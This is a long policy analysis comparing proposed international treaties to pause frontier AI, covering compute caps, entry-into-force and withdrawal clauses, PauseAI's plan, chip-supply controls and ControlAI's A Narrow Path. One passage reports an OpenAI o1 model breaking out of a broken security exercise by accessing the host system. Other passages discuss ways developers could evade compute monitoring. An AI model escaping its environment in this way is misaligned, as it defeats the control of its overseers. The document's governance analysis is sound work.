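A state that joined the Miotti and Wasil treaty would have to prohibit civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, it would have to require developers and users to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days, and a thousand such chips would reach 10²⁴ in the same time. The treaty would also forbid human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need.

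The companion policy paper, *Taking control*, describes 10²⁴ FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT and gives several reasons for setting the cap there. In a 1998 forecast, computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 already outscored most human candidates in the bar exam, and some laboratory leaders expected human-level AI within a few years. The vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. These reasons support a low cap, but they would support 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP about as well. Other drafters have chosen very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals whose bans start at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

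The treaty's definition of FLOP could become a loophole, though negotiators could fix it with a one-line change. It counts only "single-precision (32-bit)" operations, whereas developers do most of the computation for training large models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A government that wanted to protect its companies could argue that most of their computation does not count.

The list of banned activities matters more for a state deciding whether to join. It covers "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use", with no exception for systems that already exist. The March 2023 letter had left companies free to sell their current models. Under this treaty, a member would have had to take GPT-4, which was far above the cap, off its market. It would also have to stop people from running models they had already downloaded. One example is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama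 3, which the American company Meta released for anyone to download in April 2024. Training it on about 15 trillion text fragments took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to give up more to join with each year since 2023, because businesses and governments now rely on many more systems above the cap.

Members would have few means of checking one another. Each would report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". The treaty never defines a large concentration, as one reader pointed out when Wasil posted the draft online, and it does not identify the authorities. Members would only have to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance and adjust both thresholds. Inspections by independent evaluators would also depend on a later agreement. The ban would apply to each member as soon as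 it joined, perhaps years before anyone could verify that the others were obeying it. Close allies might accept that, but the United States and China probably would not.

### Article XIII, clause by clause

Article XIII opens the treaty for signature by all states until it enters into force, after which states join by accession. Two ratifications bring the treaty into force, so the signing period could close within months, before most governments had finished studying the text. A state that missed it could not signal its support by signing. It also would not be bound by the duty the Vienna Convention places on signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before joining.

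The treaty enters into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it. The clause does not name any state, set a minimum share of the world's chips, or require either state to have a company capable of training a system above the cap. The older treaties among Miotti's models had stricter rules; the Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named governments and forty others, and the Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications.

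For a state that joins later, the treaty takes effect on the 30th day after it deposits its ratification or accession. A large state such as the United States could still protect itself by withholding its ratification until China was ready to deposit one on the same day, as the two countries did with the Paris Agreement. Article XIII allows this but does nothing to bring it about. If the United States ratified early to encourage China, it would have to comply with the cap within weeks.

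A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events in a notice to the UN Secretary-General and remains bound for six more months. The wording closely follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though that treaty requires only three months' notice. Each member judges for itself whether events are extraordinary, but others may still dispute its departure. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

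Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement of this kind, because the fastest builders so far have needed about four months to build a frontier data centre. If a state outside the agreement had just obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and started building a data centre for them, a member that gave notice at that point could leave before the outsider was ready to train. But Finke assumes that China and all of NATO have already joined, and that any outsider is much weaker. If the treaty needed only two ratifications to take effect, the outsider could be China, which already has large data centres.

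Finke also mentions that a state might be able to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. He thinks a realistic chance that an outsider will overtake the members might qualify. But Article 62 only covers changes that the parties did not foresee, and a government that had joined while China stayed out would find it hard to argue that this one was unforeseen.

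### Two small states, then the United States

If New Zealand and Costa Rica ratified the treaty, the second of them on 1 March, it would enter into force on 30 April. No large training run would stop, because neither country has a frontier developer. But both governments would have to ban the use of GPT-4 and everything stronger, test emergency plans for halting training runs, set up a hotline between their leaders and meet in Geneva at least once a year. Their citizens would lose the best AI products without being any safer from the next ones, so even two ratifications would probably not be easy to get.

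If the United States and Britain ratified on 1 September, then from 1 October American companies would have to stop training above the cap and withdraw their leading products. Article IX would also require the United States to negotiate in good faith on ending the AI arms race, but China, its main competitor, would have no obligations because it is not a member. The treaty would not stop American firms from selling chips to Chinese ones, because it bans the transfer of AI systems above the cap but not of the hardware used to train them.

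If American intelligence reported in late November that a Chinese laboratory was about to take the lead, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 1 December, it would be free of the ban on 1 June, eight months after the ban took effect. Finke estimates the American lead over China at around seven months. If Chinese developers had kept up their pace, they would be about a month ahead by June, before counting the time American companies would need to restart.

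More generally, a state with a lead of *L* months keeps some of it only if it gives notice of withdrawal within *L* − 6 months of being bound. A state seven months ahead has one month to decide, and a state less than six months ahead falls behind even if it gives notice on the first day. As with the 2023 letter, this arithmetic probably overstates the rival's gain, but the withdrawal clause still gives little protection to a leading state that joins before its rival. A four-month notice period would have left the United States about a month ahead in this example.

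### The case for two ratifications and the case against

Miotti does not explain why two ratifications should be enough, but *Taking control* describes a sequence of events in which the number makes more sense. One major country would first impose a national compute cap, for example through an American or British government order, and build a system for halting dangerous training runs. It would then draft the treaty and present it at another summit six months after the British one. Most of the major AI powers would have signed within twelve months of the British summit.

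Under this plan, a country exposes itself to its rivals when it adopts its own ban, well before the treaty. Making that ban compulsory by treaty takes little more from the country, although it can no longer change its mind quickly. The low entry threshold means the treaty takes effect as soon as a second country ratifies it. The plan envisaged that the United States, Britain and China would all recognise the danger and agree to avoid a nationalistic race. States that hesitated would face export controls on advanced chips and perhaps sanctions, while those that joined would get technical expertise. The treaty contains none of these incentives, so its members would have to arrange them separately.

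The schedule failed at its first step because no government imposed a national cap. A second summit did take place about six months later, in Seoul in May 2024. Companies made voluntary safety commitments there, the kind of measure *Taking control* had rejected as inadequate.

The two-ratification rule can also be defended without that plan, because it prevents any government from keeping the treaty out of force by refusing to join, as hold-outs have done with the nuclear test ban. Members could start reporting their hardware and negotiating the agency while larger states decided whether to join. The rule would be most valuable if a serious AI accident made several governments want a ban. Each could join a treaty already in force and be bound within about a month, without waiting for dozens of other legislatures to ratify it.

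Low ratification thresholds have worked for other treaties. The 1956 slavery convention needed only two ratifications, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights needs five, three of them from the Council's member states (Engadget, *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*). A government that acts against slavery or protects its citizens' rights against abuses of AI does some good even if other governments don't. But halting its most advanced AI projects does a government much less good if a rival's projects continue, and may leave it worse off.

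The two-ratification rule could also fail to build momentum among the states that matter. The first members would negotiate the agency among themselves, and outsiders would have no seat. If those members were the United States and its allies, China would later have to accept inspectors and thresholds chosen by its rivals. The text sets no voting rule, so a late joiner could not tell how much influence it would have. Because ratifying brings no assurance about what other states will do, a cautious government does better to wait. If the treaty had instead required both the United States and China to ratify before it took effect, the United States could have ratified first as a signal and remained free to continue training above the cap until China ratified too. On balance, the two-ratification rule suits states that have already decided to stop alone, but it offers almost nothing to a state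 that will stop only if its rival does.

Splitting the treaty could have kept an early start without this drawback, but the published draft applies the same entry threshold to its light duties and its very demanding ban. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, in which states first agree on general commitments and institutions and then add specific duties through later agreements called protocols. Two states could safely start the hotline, hardware reports and whistleblower protections in the Miotti and Wasil draft. The ban could go into a protocol that would take effect only once both the United States and China had joined.

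In a published comment on the draft, one reader worried that Article VII, on distributing the benefits of safe AI worldwide, might put off some countries, presumably those with the most to share. Because the article requires only good-faith collaboration, it would place little burden on those countries, but it also gives poorer countries little reason to join.

*Taking control* would let only an international consortium train systems above the cap. Another reader objected to this exemption and thought the treaty, which does not mention the consortium, should continue to leave it out. The reader argued that people can accept a ban on building something too dangerous if it applies to everyone, but not if it exempts a supposedly more responsible group over which they have no control. Article VI of the treaty leaves the question partly open. It would have the future agency research "highly powerful"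 AI systems, and would allow the agency to lift the moratorium given compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The Chinese or US government would want to know who would run that research before joining, and the treaty leaves this to later negotiation.

### The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation

Bilge's treaty explicitly exempts a Joint AI Safety Laboratory from the limit on national developers, according to Scholefield and colleagues. National developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train a model, a limit ten times stricter than Miotti and Wasil's. The joint laboratory could train models up to an absolute cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 250 times the national limit and slightly more than the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The laboratory would also research safety and alignment, and an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission would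 oversee the arrangement.

The laboratory, like the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, would have appealed mostly to countries without leading AI companies. The offer has become less attractive even to them, since the leading developers have long since passed GPT-4 and a laboratory limited to models of GPT-4's size could not catch up with a country that stayed out. Scholefield and colleagues describe the upper ban as unconditional, whereas Miotti and Wasil's agency could lift its moratorium. An unconditional ban avoids a dispute over who decides that AI has become safe, but it would require a leading state to give up larger systems permanently.

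It is much less clear who would have to ratify TAISC. In their discussion of treaties, Scholefield and colleagues describe the commission it would establish but do not mention an entry threshold. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, the letter from Bilge's group, does not specify who would have to ratify it either, and a published exchange about the letter covered only the compute limits. One reader asked whether a compute "threshold" meant a maximum that nobody could exceed, and another replied that they interpreted it that way.

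Miotti's bibliography lists TAISC as a "treaty blueprint", so negotiators would still have had to settle its final terms. If their text had no entry-into-force clause, the Vienna Convention would by default require every negotiating state to consent before the treaty took effect. The United States would then not have to stop before China, as long as both had taken part in the talks. But any other negotiating government could block the treaty indefinitely by withholding its consent.

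## PauseAI's treaty proposal

PauseAI is an international protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. According to PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, its first goal was to persuade one government to host a summit, because it believed treaties begin at summits. Its proposal is a short policy plan on its website, without the numbered articles of the Miotti and Wasil draft. PauseAI has revised the plan several times, changing who would have to take part.

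### From every UN member to the United States and China

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty that "needs to be signed by all UN member states". If the treaty could not take effect until all 193 members joined, North Korea could block it, and so could any small state that wanted a favour in return. The nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by only 44 specific states, and after thirty years it is still not in force. PauseAI may not have meant the sentence so strictly, since a signature alone usually does not bind a state.

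PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which now has 197 parties, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. None of these treaties needed more than 65 ratifications to enter into force, and most other countries joined afterwards, some of them decades later.

By February 2025, PauseAI had counted three summits without a binding agreement. PauseAI (2025) concluded that ordinary treaty-making was slow and prone to vetoes, and dropped the sentence about UN members. It called for a new treaty-making process that would be fast, have "buy-in from all countries" and give no single country a veto. It described American and Chinese involvement as "crucial".

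Naming the United States and China was an improvement, because a treaty without them would not cover most frontier AI development. But "involvement" could mean anything from attending the talks to ratifying the treaty. For example, the United States was involved in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the start but has never ratified it.

In the 5 April 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2026) still calls for a global pause because it does not expect competing countries or companies to pause for long if others carry on. The main addition since February 2025 is that a large enough coalition of members could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system. PauseAI has also looked beyond the two leading powers for a government to start the process. In February 2026 it demonstrated outside the European Parliament to ask the European Union to open negotiations on a global treaty.

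### What the treaty would control

PauseAI wants an agency, which it now calls the AI Safety Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In PauseAI's 2025 version, new training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, would need the agency's approval. The agency would also test models for dangerous capabilities before approving their deployment. One billion parameters is a low threshold, since a model that size can run on a laptop. Training one on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the agency would have to review many university and small-company projects.

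A stricter rule covers the largest general-purpose models, which developers could train only if someone could guarantee their safety. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, a model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers expect its capabilities to exceed a set level.

In 2024, the proposal set its capability limit at the level of GPT-4. In 2025, it changed the limit to a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which is roughly what GPT-4 had scored. GPT-4's training probably took about twice the proposal's FLOP limit, so GPT-4 itself would count as a model "more powerful than GPT-4", which makes the two limits slightly inconsistent.

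The capability condition is meant to catch smaller models that become dangerous through better training methods. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* admits that such a cap is tricky to enforce, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. This could cause serious disputes between rival states. If the Chinese government said that a planned model would score 85%, American inspectors could not disprove this until training ended.

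A state would give up less by joining PauseAI's treaty than by joining the Miotti and Wasil treaty, which would have forced members to take GPT-4 off the market. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. PauseAI could easily promise this when few models exceeded the treaty's limits, but many commercial models now do. A treaty written now would need to exempt those models, or their owners would press governments not to join.

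The pause could be permanent, because PauseAI accepts that the problem of controlling superhuman AI may have no solution. Its March 2026 charter instead calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place" (PauseAI, 2026). Governments could in principle meet that condition by agreeing on standards before scientists agreed that the systems were safe. The charter's version is more attractive to a state worried about being stuck behind a rival, but it is a weaker safeguard.

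If someone built a safe superhuman system, the coalition veto in PauseAI's 2026 version would apply to its deployment, including its instructions and the values its developers instilled in it. This gives countries without an AI industry a good reason to join, since a country outside the treaty would have no say. The effect on the United States and China depends on what counts as a coalition. Both powers could be unable to use a system they had built if thirty small states were enough, but smaller countries would gain much less if the coalition had to include one of the two. Either way, the veto would protect members only after the treaty took effect, so it would not reassure a government deciding whether to stop before its rivals.

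### Asking one country to stop first

PauseAI wrote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now". It singles out the United States, or even California alone, because nearly all the leading AI companies are there. It also says that nobody can expect countries to risk their competitive advantage for long unless others pause too.

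These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about what a country should do and the other about what it is likely to do. But neither version specifies how long a government should hold out, which it would need to know. The pause has no fixed end date either, since PauseAI rejects the six months in the 2023 pause letter and wants development to stay paused until there is broad consensus that developers can build frontier AI safely. A country that followed this advice would begin an indefinite pause that PauseAI does not expect it to maintain.

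PauseAI's other pages differ on whether one country could pause alone. On its feasibility page, PauseAI writes that a ban in the United States would be enough to pause cutting-edge development, and that China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind", so it would not matter if they joined a treaty somewhat later. But *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 PauseAI project page, argues that no single country is likely to manage a pause, because slowing down would put it at an economic and geopolitical disadvantage.

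The optimistic view depends on a long American lead, but Finke estimates the lead at about seven months. The Paris Agreement, one of the fastest large treaties, took about that long to go from opening for signature to entry into force, after years of negotiation. If the United States paused now and waited for a treaty, the pause would probably outlast the country's lead.

A pause with an expiry date would fit PauseAI's view of what countries will tolerate. For example, the United States could pause for three months and announce that it would resume unless China paused too. Alternatively, both countries could first make conditional promises to pause. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent pause protests, has proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex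 Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue about an opponent who interprets every proposal as a call for America to stop alone.

Alexander also quotes PauseAI's FAQ as evidence that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". This fairly describes PauseAI's main goal, but the sentence he quotes says only that PauseAI is "primarily asking for an international pause". The 2024 and 2025 versions of the proposal also asked individual countries to go first, so critics who object to that request have not misread the proposal.

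### The answer on China

PauseAI argues in its FAQ that China regulates AI more strictly than almost any other country, and that a controlling government has more reason to fear a technology it cannot control. It adds that only China mentioned a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. This evidence dates from 2023 and is fairly weak. China's chatbot rules deal largely with what the public may read, and a government can censor chatbots while pushing its companies to build better ones.

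The stronger argument in PauseAI's FAQ is that China, which must also sign the treaty, should want one that guarantees other nations will stop and has adequate enforcement. The same reasoning applies to the United States, but it only works if both countries are bound at about the same time. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version includes a rule to ensure this.

Another reason for China to agree, given in Alexander's dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, is that it is behind in the race and so has a stronger incentive to pause than the United States has. A joint halt would protect China from an American breakthrough. But it would also keep China in second place, so a government that expected to overtake the United States might refuse.

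### How PauseAI thinks a pause could backfire

PauseAI's page on how a pause might go wrong discusses thirteen risks, several of which depend on which countries join. If one country pauses and others continue, a less cooperative country may build the first human-level AI. PauseAI calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma and proposes a treaty with strong enforcement. Countries that do not comply would face economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, perhaps military intervention. PauseAI does not distinguish between a member that cheats and a state that never joined.

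A ban might also lead developers to work in secret. PauseAI answers that large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and specialised buildings, and that governments can track chip sales. It expects non-state groups to need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to gather enough resources in secret.

Hardware progress would make both problems worse over time. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who noted that the computing power a buyer gets for a given price doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁵ FLOP limit would cost a sixteenth as much after ten years and 1/256 as much after twenty, so many more countries could afford to break the ban. Belrose herself worried that developers would use the extra computing power all at once when the pause ended, causing a sudden jump in capabilities.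 PauseAI therefore supports pausing relevant hardware improvements too. That would make the treaty harder to join for countries such as Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies depend on making better chips.

PauseAI also warns that a political compromise could be worse than no pause. Its examples are a national pause that lets a worse actor reach human-level AI first, and an international pause without proper enforcement. It hopes to reduce this risk by being "consistent and clear" about what it wants. However, it has not been consistent or clear about national pauses, since it has urged individual countries to adopt them but elsewhere lists them among the possible failures.

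### Every country's agreement, but no country's veto

The 2025 version's demands also conflict. It calls for a process "impervious to vetoes by any single country", but requiring all countries to agree before the treaty takes effect would give each of them a veto, and requiring American and Chinese participation would give those two a veto even if no other country had one. PauseAI does not explain how to reconcile these demands.

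One way to reconcile them is to apply the no-veto rule only to the negotiations. Countries could adopt the text by majority vote, as they did with the nuclear test ban treaty. That vote removed India's veto over the text, but India could still block the treaty from entering into force.

"Buy-in" could also mean broad support that can grow after the treaty starts. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* fits this reading, since it observes that treaties often start with a small group of countries and others join later. The treaty could take effect once the United States, China and a modest number of other states had ratified it, with universal membership as a later goal. The United States and China could then each block the treaty, but no other country could. PauseAI would have to either drop its demand that no single country have a veto or accept a treaty that might start without one of the two powers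 it calls crucial.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of the proposal contains an entry-into-force clause. If the treaty also lacked one, the Vienna Convention's default rule would give every negotiating state the veto that PauseAI wanted to remove.

### Controlling the chip supply

Besides a treaty, PauseAI describes a "unilateral supply-chain pause". The American company Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that print their circuits. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies paused, the whole AI industry would pause. In December 2025 PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence.

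A halt in chip deliveries would not stop AI training, because data centres could keep using the chips they already have, so PauseAI's claim goes too far. But a halt would limit growth in computing capacity, and very few governments would have to agree to it. According to PauseAI's project page, TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, and ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced ones. ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan.

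*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, sets out how governments could use this control. It proposes combining restrictions built into chips, records of where chips go, and legal limits on production and export. Under its "offline licensing" scheme, each chip would receive a budget of calculations. Software on the chip would count them and shut the chip down, or slow it severely, when the budget ran out. The owner would then need a new licence from a regulator or treaty body, which could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country. The scheme would work without an internet connection, so a regulator could stop a chip years after its sale.

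The paper estimates that a software update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. A sealed hardware module that enforced a limit on calculations would be much harder to defeat, but would take several years to develop. Even then, a developer could split one large training run into smaller jobs that each stayed under the limit. Limits on how many chips can work together have also become less useful, because DeepMind researchers achieved comparable results with chips connected at about a hundredth of the speed that large training runs used to need.

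Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a "Chip Producers Alliance" for production quotas, with the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as example participants. The body that tracks chipmaking equipment could be a formal treaty organisation or a "coordinated regime among major chip-producing nations". If such a group controlled who received advanced chips, most other countries could not train a frontier model whether or not they signed a treaty, so their signatures would matter much less than the producers'. Taiwan makes most of these chips but is not a UN member, so even a treaty signed by every UN member, as PauseAI wanted in 2024, would have lacked its signature.

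China is the obvious exception. According to PauseAI, it already has large data centres, and its chipmaker SMIC could produce 7-nanometre AI chips by mid-2024, about three years behind the leading process and with many defective chips. Export controls could slow China down without its consent, but only while its own factories lagged. They would also not assure China that American companies had stopped. PauseAI does not treat chip control as a substitute for a treaty and, on the same project page, calls an international agreement "the only way out".

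## A Narrow Path and its three phases

In 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building it for at least twenty years. Its authors included ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and Tolga Bilge, the people behind the two 2023 compute-cap treaties. They wanted countries to agree on a response to the risk of extinction because they saw dangers in one power imposing a response on the others.

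Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international bodies so that rivalry between governments does not undo those laws. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to build "transformative AI under human control", meaning systems that could change the whole economy without being superintelligent.

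### Phase 0: laws a country can pass by itself

The twenty years are a design target. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the number a "forcing function" because it made the authors ask whether they expected their measures to hold that long. He chose twenty because governments build institutions slowly and the science of controlling AI has barely begun. The authors thought superintelligence might arrive within three to fifteen years, so governments would have to pass the laws soon.

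Other AI development would continue. Miotti expected AI to automate most work even without superintelligence, so Phase 0 sounds much easier to accept than a treaty that takes existing products off the market. The size of that advantage depends on what the rules let developers build.

The most demanding rule forbids using AI to improve AI. Miotti argued that a system able to improve itself or other systems would soon escape every other limit. A Narrow Path applies the rule only to "found systems", its term for AI that developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have used GPT-4 for significant help in building GPT-5, but it could have used AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5, and Nvidia could still use AI to design chips.

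One reader of the announcement objected that this rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that their definition limits it to a very small share of AI activities. A reader then asked whether nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, counts as "found" in this sense. It does, but the rule restricts only one use of such systems, so it would hardly affect most businesses. It would greatly affect the leading laboratories, which rely on AI for far more of their research than they did in 2024. A country that hosts those laboratories may now lose more from this rule than from any other part of Phase 0.

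A second rule covers AI that can break out of the environment its developer put it in. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken computer-security exercise in 2024. The model gained access to the system running the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that. Rival governments could probably agree on this rule more easily than on the first, since neither gains from an AI that escapes its developer's control.

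Before releasing a system, developers would also have to show what it can and cannot do. Miotti compared this to engineers calculating how many cars a bridge can carry. Showing this is fairly easy for a program that only reads cancer scans and much harder for a general chatbot. Still, a developer could, for example, show that a model had learned no chemistry because its training data contained none.

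Finally, developers would need licences for models above certain compute thresholds. To catch models that become dangerous with less computation, A Narrow Path proposes testing AI against human remote workers. A model that outperforms them would count as having crossed the compute threshold. The test partly addresses one reader's objection that the plan's main weakness is better training methods, which governments cannot easily block by watching large data centres. As with PauseAI's capability limit, though, regulators could run the test only after training.

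National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce all this. They could shut down training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* calls for each country to pass the rules into national law first, and for an international agreement to commit countries to the same limits. ControlAI has since launched a lobbying campaign that applies the plan's principles, according to its *Designing the DIP*. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* says nations must "lead the way by implementing these measures domestically first" and then build support for a treaty. A ControlAI brief written for use in any country suggests that a government turn its AI safety institute, which tests advanced models, into an independent regulator with licensing powers, a step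 it could take without other countries' agreement.

### Phase 1: a commission and a shared laboratory

Phase 1 requires more than one country to start. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that countries that restrain themselves while others rush ahead will eventually ask why they are doing so, and that this pressure weakens safety rules. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would therefore monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member has a licensing system and enforces the safety rules. Members would also monitor each other.

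*A Narrow Path* would limit both the computing power of each data centre and the size of each training run. These limits are meant to lengthen what nuclear inspectors call breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from the legal limit to the banned result.

If the members feared a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP and limited each data centre to 10,000 chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would take about 32 years. An owner who smuggled in ten times the legal number of chips would still need almost three. Miotti, however, spoke of a "pretty high limit". With a million chips per data centre, the same run would take under four months, leaving other countries little time to notice and respond. A limit low enough to give years of warning would require the leading countries to break up or shut down their largest data centres.

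A cheater could also spread one training run across many data centres. Miotti replied that slow connections between the centres make this inefficient and that strong monitoring could deal with what remains. His first point is weaker now that developers have learned to train with much slower connections. For the longer term, he favoured chips that can report whether a training run has a valid licence, which would give inspectors a clearer view than they have of nuclear material. He wanted governments to start ordinary inspections without waiting for such chips.

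Members would also run a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). It could do more advanced research than private companies, under security like that of a national defence programme, and would share results with members once it had shown them to be safe. GUARD resembles the Multinational AGI Consortium, which *Taking control* paired with a compute cap in 2023. One reader suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to its models to make the plan easier for industry to accept.

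The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked why a country such as Nigeria should join if its economy might grow faster outside. Miotti answered that uncontrolled superintelligence threatens Nigeria too, and that members would receive GUARD's discoveries. Docker doubted that GUARD would share them, because a discovery useful for medicine may also be useful for weapons. Miotti conceded that GUARD might release some results only to member governments and others only after proving them safe. A country deciding whether to join would therefore not know which discoveries it would receive. Nigeria has no frontier laboratory, so it would still give up far less by joining GUARD than the United States or China would, as with the consortium.

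Countries that did not join would not receive GUARD's results and could face sanctions. Miotti described a system in which "some countries get together and decide to implement this" and then sanction those that "do not follow". That wording, like PauseAI's plan, does not distinguish between members that cheat and countries that never joined.

His description suggests a coalition that starts small and grows. It doesn't specify whether the coalition must include both the United States and China, or how many ratifications would bring it into force. The executive summary doesn't either, since it gives Phase 1 only a few lines and names no country. This matters because the treaty Miotti drafted in 2023 would have taken effect once any two states ratified it. Under the same rule, Phase 1 could begin with almost nothing for its inspectors to inspect, because neither leading power would have to join.

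When Docker asked how the United States and China would ever agree, Miotti pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the ban on biological weapons and the worldwide rejection of human cloning. The atomic agency is the best of these precedents, since the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from the start and its inspectors have found violations. The biological weapons convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Human cloning has stayed rare without a binding worldwide treaty or a federal law against it in the United States, but it is a weaker precedent because a country that refrains from cloning people does not risk losing a war to one that goes ahead.

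### Phase 2: measuring intelligence

A ban on superintelligence needs a limit on what developers may build, and nobody can yet say where that limit is. Miotti compared the problem to measuring temperature, which people once did by putting their hands in hot and cold water and noting the difference. In Phase 2, scientists would develop a proper measure of intelligence. Governments could then set the limit safely below the dangerous level, as engineers do with load limits for bridges.

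The full programme assumes that Phase 1 has made the international system stable, but Miotti wanted governments to start the measurements at once, through their AI safety institutes and with economists testing AI on remote workers' tasks. A country can do this alone without weakening its position. It would also help later negotiations, because American and Chinese inspectors could hardly enforce a common limit if each side measured AI in its own way.

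### When the leader adopts Phase 0 and its rival does not

*A Narrow Path* asks countries to act "immediately", and its summary attaches no condition about rivals. If the United States passed the Phase 0 laws and China did not, the United States would still have done what the paper asks. Its next task, according to ControlAI, would be to build "enough consensus and pressure for an international treaty".

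American companies could keep improving their models until they reached the prohibited level. If they were twelve months from that level and China were seven months behind them (Finke's estimate of the gap), Chinese developers would reach it after nineteen months. Without the American laws, the first developer would reach it after twelve. Adopting Phase 0 in only one country therefore delays the first dangerous system by about the length of that country's lead, or somewhat longer if its rival had been learning from its models.

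The ban on using AI to improve AI would end the United States' lead sooner. If the ban slowed American progress to a fraction *r* of China's pace, a lead of *L* months would last *L*/(1 − *r*) months. At half China's pace, a seven-month lead would be gone after fourteen months, before American companies had reached the prohibited level.

Either way, American laws alone would fall far short of what *A Narrow Path* expects of Phase 0, which is to stop "anyone" for twenty years if governments carry it out correctly. Miotti seems to have accepted this, since he told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the task included robust safety policies "in all major AI players".

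Miotti argues that the United States should hold firm as its lead shrinks, mainly because nobody wins a race to build AI that humans cannot control. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter made the same argument. A government that accepts it still has to worry about China building superintelligence, and about the military and commercial value of systems just below the line.

Miotti considered force a last resort. He said that if cooperation fails, one country will have to compel the others to stop, which could mean nuclear war if one of them is a nuclear power. Governments should therefore "test the cooperation route" first. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would have announced the threat of airstrikes in advance. Trying cooperation first is safer, but it gives the first country to adopt a ban no deadline for deciding that cooperation has failed. Its government would keep the ban, negotiate and perhaps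 organise sanctions, while losing bargaining power each month.

A cautious government could instead pass the laws now and have them take effect on the same day as China's. It would not risk restraining itself alone, but it would lose the months of delay and the example that ControlAI hopes a first country will set.

### How a signed treaty could fail in China

A 2025 red-teaming study, which looks for weaknesses in the plan by imagining how people would defeat it, starts from the opposite assumption that China has signed. Its author wrote it for a policy sprint that Apart Research ran with ControlAI, in a format Longterm Wiki describes as a structured research hackathon. Bilge and Dave Kasten, another co-author of the plan, commented on drafts, but the study's author does not report what they thought of its conclusions.

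The study compares four assumptions behind Phase 0 with episodes from Chinese regulation of technology, finance, energy and pollution. For each assumption, the author describes how a similar failure might happen with AI and proposes a fix. This method can show that a failure is plausible but not how likely it is, and the author did not test American institutions the same way.

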